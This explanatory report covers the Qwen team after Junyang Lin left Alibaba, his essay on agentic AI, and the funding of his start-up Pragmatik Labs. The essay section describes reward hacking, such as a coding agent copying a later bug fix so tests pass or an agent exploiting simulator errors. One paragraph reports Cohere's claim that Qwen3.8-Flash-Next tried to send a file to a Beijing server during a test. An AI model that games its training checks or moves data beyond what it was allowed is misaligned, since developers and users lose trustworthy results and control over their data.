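In February, Qwen's best model was five points behind the strongest Chinese competitor on the Intelligence Index. By August it was two points behind, so on these figures the gap narrowed by three points after Lin left. If the comparison instead runs to December and uses the September version of Qwen3.8-Max, the gap widened by seven or eight points, to 12 or 13.

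The answer therefore depends on the month chosen. The method also works only if Qwen and its competitors would have improved equally had nobody left, but labs release big models at different times and can jump ahead for a few weeks. The index also changed between the dates, so a point in February is not equivalent to a point in December.

The departures may also have strengthened Qwen's competitors, since Bowen Yu reportedly went to ByteDance and Binyuan Hui to Meta.

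In the same months, Alibaba also spent far more on data centres and chips, hired Hao Zhou from Google DeepMind and put its chief executive in charge of the models. These changes could have improved Qwen overall even if Lin's departure hurt it. The reorganisations may also have done damage unrelated to his absence.

Other setbacks were unrelated to Lin. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test, Stan reports. If some companies avoided Qwen after that, a fall in its use would be weak evidence that the departures had harmed it.

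On openness, the comparison favours Lin less than many developers assumed in March. Alibaba closed its Max models while he led the team, and he did not set the company's policy alone. He might have argued for publishing Qwen4-Max, but it is far from certain he would have won.

### How long did his team's work last?

Much of what Alibaba released until August came directly from work done under Lin. Qwen3.8-Max was a larger version of the Qwen3.5 design, with the same mixture of attention layers and joint training on text and images. Qwen4-Max, which came more than eight months after Lin left, was the first flagship with a substantially new design. The Qwen team changed the model's attention, the connections between its layers and the way it represents tokens, and cut the active parameters from 95 billion to 71 billion.

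Even Qwen4 probably draws on some work done under Lin. The team tests a new design in a smaller model before it trains a flagship. Under Lin, it tried out Qwen3.5's form of attention in Qwen3-Next, which came out five months before the first Qwen3.5 model. On 26 August 2026, the team released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an early version of the Qwen4 design. The experiments behind that model must have begun months earlier, and some may date from before Lin left in March.

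Qwen3.8-27B scored 14 points higher than its predecessor with almost the same structure, and the researchers who stayed did at least some of that work after Lin had left. The improvements in agent tasks and factual reliability also came after his departure. So the inherited design doesn't mean that Lin's team had already done the hard part.

The releases up to August are therefore good evidence that the remaining team could build on existing work, but weaker evidence that it can choose new research directions as well as Lin did. Qwen4 is a better test of that, though its flagship model had been out for less than three weeks in early December.

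## What has Lin done since leaving?

Within weeks of leaving Alibaba, Junyang Lin published an essay on where AI research was heading. He then started a company in Shanghai, Pragmatik Labs, to pursue many of the same ideas. Investors reportedly valued it at $2 billion in the summer of 2026 and at $5 billion in November. It does not appear to have released a model or a product yet.

The essay, the announcement and the company's registration are public. Both valuations come from unnamed people, and the published reports name no staff except Lin.

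### The case for "agentic" thinking

Lin began his March essay with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two models that reason at length before they answer. He thought they showed that reinforcement learning works best when the scoring is reliable, as it is in mathematics and programming. Human preferences are a weaker guide, because people may reward an answer that only sounds right.

He then turned to Qwen3, which had combined two modes, quick answers and long reasoning, in one model. Early in 2025, many people on the team had wanted the model to estimate how hard each question was, answer easy ones at once and spend far more computation on hard ones. Qwen3 left most of these choices to its users.

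Lin thought the hard part was the training data. Businesses want a quick model to give short, correctly formatted answers to huge numbers of repetitive requests, such as labelling documents or filling in customer service templates. A reasoning model has to explore several approaches and keep track of its intermediate results. Training examples that teach one behaviour can weaken the other. Many customers also wanted only the quick, cheap version, which was one reason the team separated the two kinds of model again in July 2025.

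Lin still thought a combined model was the right goal, and noted that Anthropic, Z.ai and DeepSeek had all built one. He judged such models by whether they could vary their effort smoothly, since one that can't behaves like "two awkwardly stitched personalities". He didn't discuss Qwen3.5, which had merged the modes again a month earlier, so it is unclear whether he thought the second attempt had worked.

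He praised Anthropic for fitting a model's reasoning to the task. Longer reasoning isn't always better, and a model that reasons at length about everything may be prioritizing poorly.

This led to his main prediction, that "agentic thinking" would become the dominant kind. He defined it as "thinking in order to act". A reasoning model can often solve a problem without checking anything outside its own text, but an agent has to decide when to stop thinking and act, which tool to use, how to interpret incomplete results, and how to change its plan after a failure.

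A simple calculation, which is not in the essay, shows why recovering from failure matters so much. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p and any mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is:

pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. If it noticed and repaired half of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step would be 99.5%, and it would finish 61% of the time.

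### Training an agent without teaching it to cheat

When a model learns to solve mathematics problems, the training software mostly has to check its answers. An agent learns by using browsers, search engines, command lines and simulators, and each result affects what it does next. Lin therefore regarded this environment as part of the training system. He wanted researchers to care about its quality as much as they had about the variety of their data. A good environment is realistic and stable, has tasks of suitable difficulty, and can run a great many attempts.

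It must also be hard to cheat. Lin called reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly, the hardest problem in training agents. For example, a developer might train a coding agent to fix an old bug in a public project. If the agent's copy of the project includes later changes, the agent can find the original fix and paste it in. The tests pass and training reinforces the copying, so the score rises although the agent has learned little about fixing bugs. A search engine creates a similar risk, because the agent may look up the answers.

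Lin also expected more of a system's intelligence to come from several agents working together. One would plan the work and pass it to specialists, which could hand smaller tasks to other agents. Each agent would then have less irrelevant material to handle. He concluded that labs would compete less on reinforcement learning algorithms and more on their environments and the software around their agents.

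钛媒体, which published Qwen's Chinese translation of the essay, did not consider the ideas especially new. That is fair, since other labs were already training agents and Qwen3.5 had relied heavily on such training. The essay is more valuable as a frank account of Qwen3's problems by the person who led the team. 钛媒体 also suggested, correctly, that the essay might hint at Lin's next company.

Lin's other public comments that spring seem to have been short. In a post on X, he called critical thinking "essential in the era of agents" and recommended debating with oneself by listing reasons.

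### What Pragmatik Labs wants to build

Lin announced Pragmatik Labs on X early on 12 August, the day Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. The company's main Chinese entity, Yuyong (Shanghai) Technology, dates from 13 May, according to China Daily's *Ex-Alibaba Qwen engineer launches new AI startup in Shanghai* (2026).

The name comes from pragmatics, the study of meaning in context. For example, most people understand "Can you open the window?" as a request, although it is literally a question about ability. Lin wrote that he had studied linguistics because a friend recommended pragmatics, and that "the name just means being back to where it happens". He also linked the name to pragmaticism, a philosophical term. Dina (2026), in *The man who built Qwen has a new lab*, takes this to mean judging a system by how well it works in the world instead of by benchmark scores.

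Pragmatik's website divides the work into four parts, which 第一财经 and 智东西's *林俊旸官宣AI创企语用科技！腾讯投了，做Agent* (2026) both describe:

- **Digital agents** would do office work, help run businesses and handle large industrial workflows.
- **Physical agents** would adapt to real surroundings and carry out long tasks there, for example as robots.
- **Research to product** means putting new research into real use and letting the results guide the next round of research.
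- **Long horizons** covers systems that go beyond current methods and could speed up scientific progress.

The third is a way of working rather than a kind of agent like the first two. Lin already favoured it at Alibaba, where he wanted researchers to think like product managers, according to 凤凰网. He could only do this to a limited extent there because another business group ran the Qwen app. At his own company he can decide on both the research and the product.

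In May, Yicai Global (2026) cited a 36Kr report that Lin's new company would focus on world models and embodied intelligence, among other areas. A world model predicts how an environment will change, including in response to an action, and embodied intelligence is AI that controls a robot or other machine. The August announcement gave digital agents equal weight, so either Lin broadened the plan after the spring or the early reports described only part of it.

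Digital agents are a sensible place to start, because the physical half will probably be slower and more expensive. By Lin's standard, a good environment has to support many attempts. A lab can run a thousand copies of a test computer and reset them in seconds, but it would have to buy and repair a thousand robots. Simulated robots are much cheaper, but an agent may learn to exploit errors in the simulation and then fail in the real world.

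Lin has a short record in robotics. He set up a robotics group inside Qwen in October 2025, but he became known for language models and models that combine text and images.

### Who works there, and has it released anything?

36Kr reported in May that the company had hired people from ByteDance and Tencent, according to Yicai Global. De la Maza's summary of the same report, *AI Pioneer Lin Junyang Launches Embodied AI Startup*, also mentions hires with international backgrounds. Neither account mentions former Qwen colleagues. The columnist 老编聊科技 claims the team came out of Qwen but doesn't name any members.

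Both accounts could be true of different members of the team. Some of them had worked with Lin for a long time, so it would be surprising if nobody from Qwen had followed him, but there is no public confirmation that anyone did.

老编聊科技 noted that the company's website had no product demonstration, model details or release dates at launch. Reports of its second funding round in November mentioned no release either. Lin championed open weights at Alibaba, but Pragmatik seems to have made no public promise to publish its own. A company without a cloud business might have less to gain from open weights than Alibaba does.

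### Who paid for it?

Two venture capital firms, Gaorong Ventures and HSG (HongShan, formerly Sequoia China), led the first round. In May, Osawa and Yang reported in The Information article *Former Alibaba Star Researcher Starts New AI Lab, Seeks $2 Billion Valuation* that both firms were in talks with Lin, citing two people with direct knowledge of the matter.

The Information later reported that Gaorong and HSG had invested $100 million each and Tencent $20 million, according to 每日经济新闻's *前阿里千问技术负责人林俊旸创办AI公司，估值20亿美元，腾讯跟投* (2026). Bloomberg reported the second round in November, as summarised in TechNode's *Ex-Qwen chief’s Pragmatik Labs raises funding at $5 billion valuation* (2026).

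| When in 2026 | What happened | Amount | Valuation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Talks about a first round | Several hundred million dollars | About $2 billion | Two unnamed people, in The Information |
| June | First round completed | $220 million from three investors | About $2 billion | Unnamed people, in The Information |
| 12 August | Lin names four backers | Not given | Not given | Lin's post |
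| November | Second round completed | Tens of millions of dollars | $5 billion | Unnamed people, in Bloomberg |

TechNode dates the first round to August, probably because Lin announced it then. Preqin, an investment data company, dates it to June.

The fourth backer was the Shanghai Future Industries Fund, which has 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion), all from the city government. Dina reports that the fund has a planned life of 15 years, with a possible three-year extension. This makes it a better fit for a company with no product than a fund that needs its money back quickly. Several Chinese outlets named the fund the same day, although Dina calls it the investor "nobody else reported".

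Nobody seems to have reported how much the fund invested, but it may have been about $20 million. Company records cited by 每日经济新闻 show that outside investors held 12% of the company, a share worth $240 million at a valuation of $2 billion. The three other backers reportedly paid a total of $220 million, which leaves $20 million for the fund. This estimate could easily be wrong, because the valuation is approximate and there may be smaller investors whom Lin didn't name.

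The November round brought in HyT Capital, CDH Investments and the carmaker Geely, though the evidence for their involvement is weaker than for the valuation. 新浪财经's *阿里前AI核心人物所创企业估值翻倍至50亿美元* (2026) reports that only one of the unnamed sources listed them, and that neither they nor Pragmatik responded to requests for comment. Geely has both vehicles and factories, so it could be a useful partner for physical agents, but no joint project has been reported.

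### What the valuations measure

In March, a ByteDance executive put Lin's value at a minimum of $100 million. Pragmatik's first valuation was $2 billion and its second, eight months after the executive's estimate, was $5 billion, though Lin's own value did not rise 50-fold in that time.

The executive was making an offhand remark about how much one researcher could be worth, perhaps to an employer. It was neither an offer nor a calculation. A start-up's valuation comes from the price of a small part of the company:

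valuation = money invested ÷ share of the company received

At a valuation of $2 billion, $220 million buys 11% of the company. The investors were also paying for a team, the company's cash and a small chance of enormous success. An investor could justify the $2 billion valuation if they thought Pragmatik had a 5% chance of one day being worth $40 billion and a 95% chance of failing completely.

The $5 billion figure is even weaker evidence of what most investors think. If the second round raised $50 million, the new investors bought only 1% of the company. Pragmatik may also have planned the higher price for months. 老编聊科技 reported that it was considering another round as soon as it had finished the first, and Preqin gives $5 billion as the target. The rise in valuation is good evidence that Lin could still attract investors in November, but weak evidence that the lab had made technical progress.

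Neither valuation measures Lin's wealth. In August he controlled 88% of the company, a stake that would be worth $1.76 billion at the first valuation. But he held 20% directly and the rest through two other entities, where some of the shares may be meant for employees. He also couldn't easily sell a large stake in a company with no product.

Keeping so much of the company left Lin with less money to spend than some competitors. De la Maza compares Pragmatik with two other young companies working on world models. World Labs, founded by the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion. AMI Labs, led by the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Saining Xie, raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment. Each sold investors roughly a fifth of the company and raised more than four times as much as Pragmatik did in its first round.

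The difference from Alibaba is far greater. Alibaba's capital spending between July and September was about $7 billion, so Pragmatik's entire first round would have covered around three days of it. Much of that spending was not for Qwen, and Lin's team there complained about a shortage of chips, but Pragmatik can afford far fewer.

If environments and the software around an agent matter more than the model, as Lin's essay suggests, a small lab like Pragmatik doesn't have to pay for a huge pre-training run. It could start from an open-weight model, such as one of the Qwen models his old team released under Apache 2.0. Training agents would still take a lot of computing power, especially if each task runs for hours. Pragmatik has not said publicly which models it is using.
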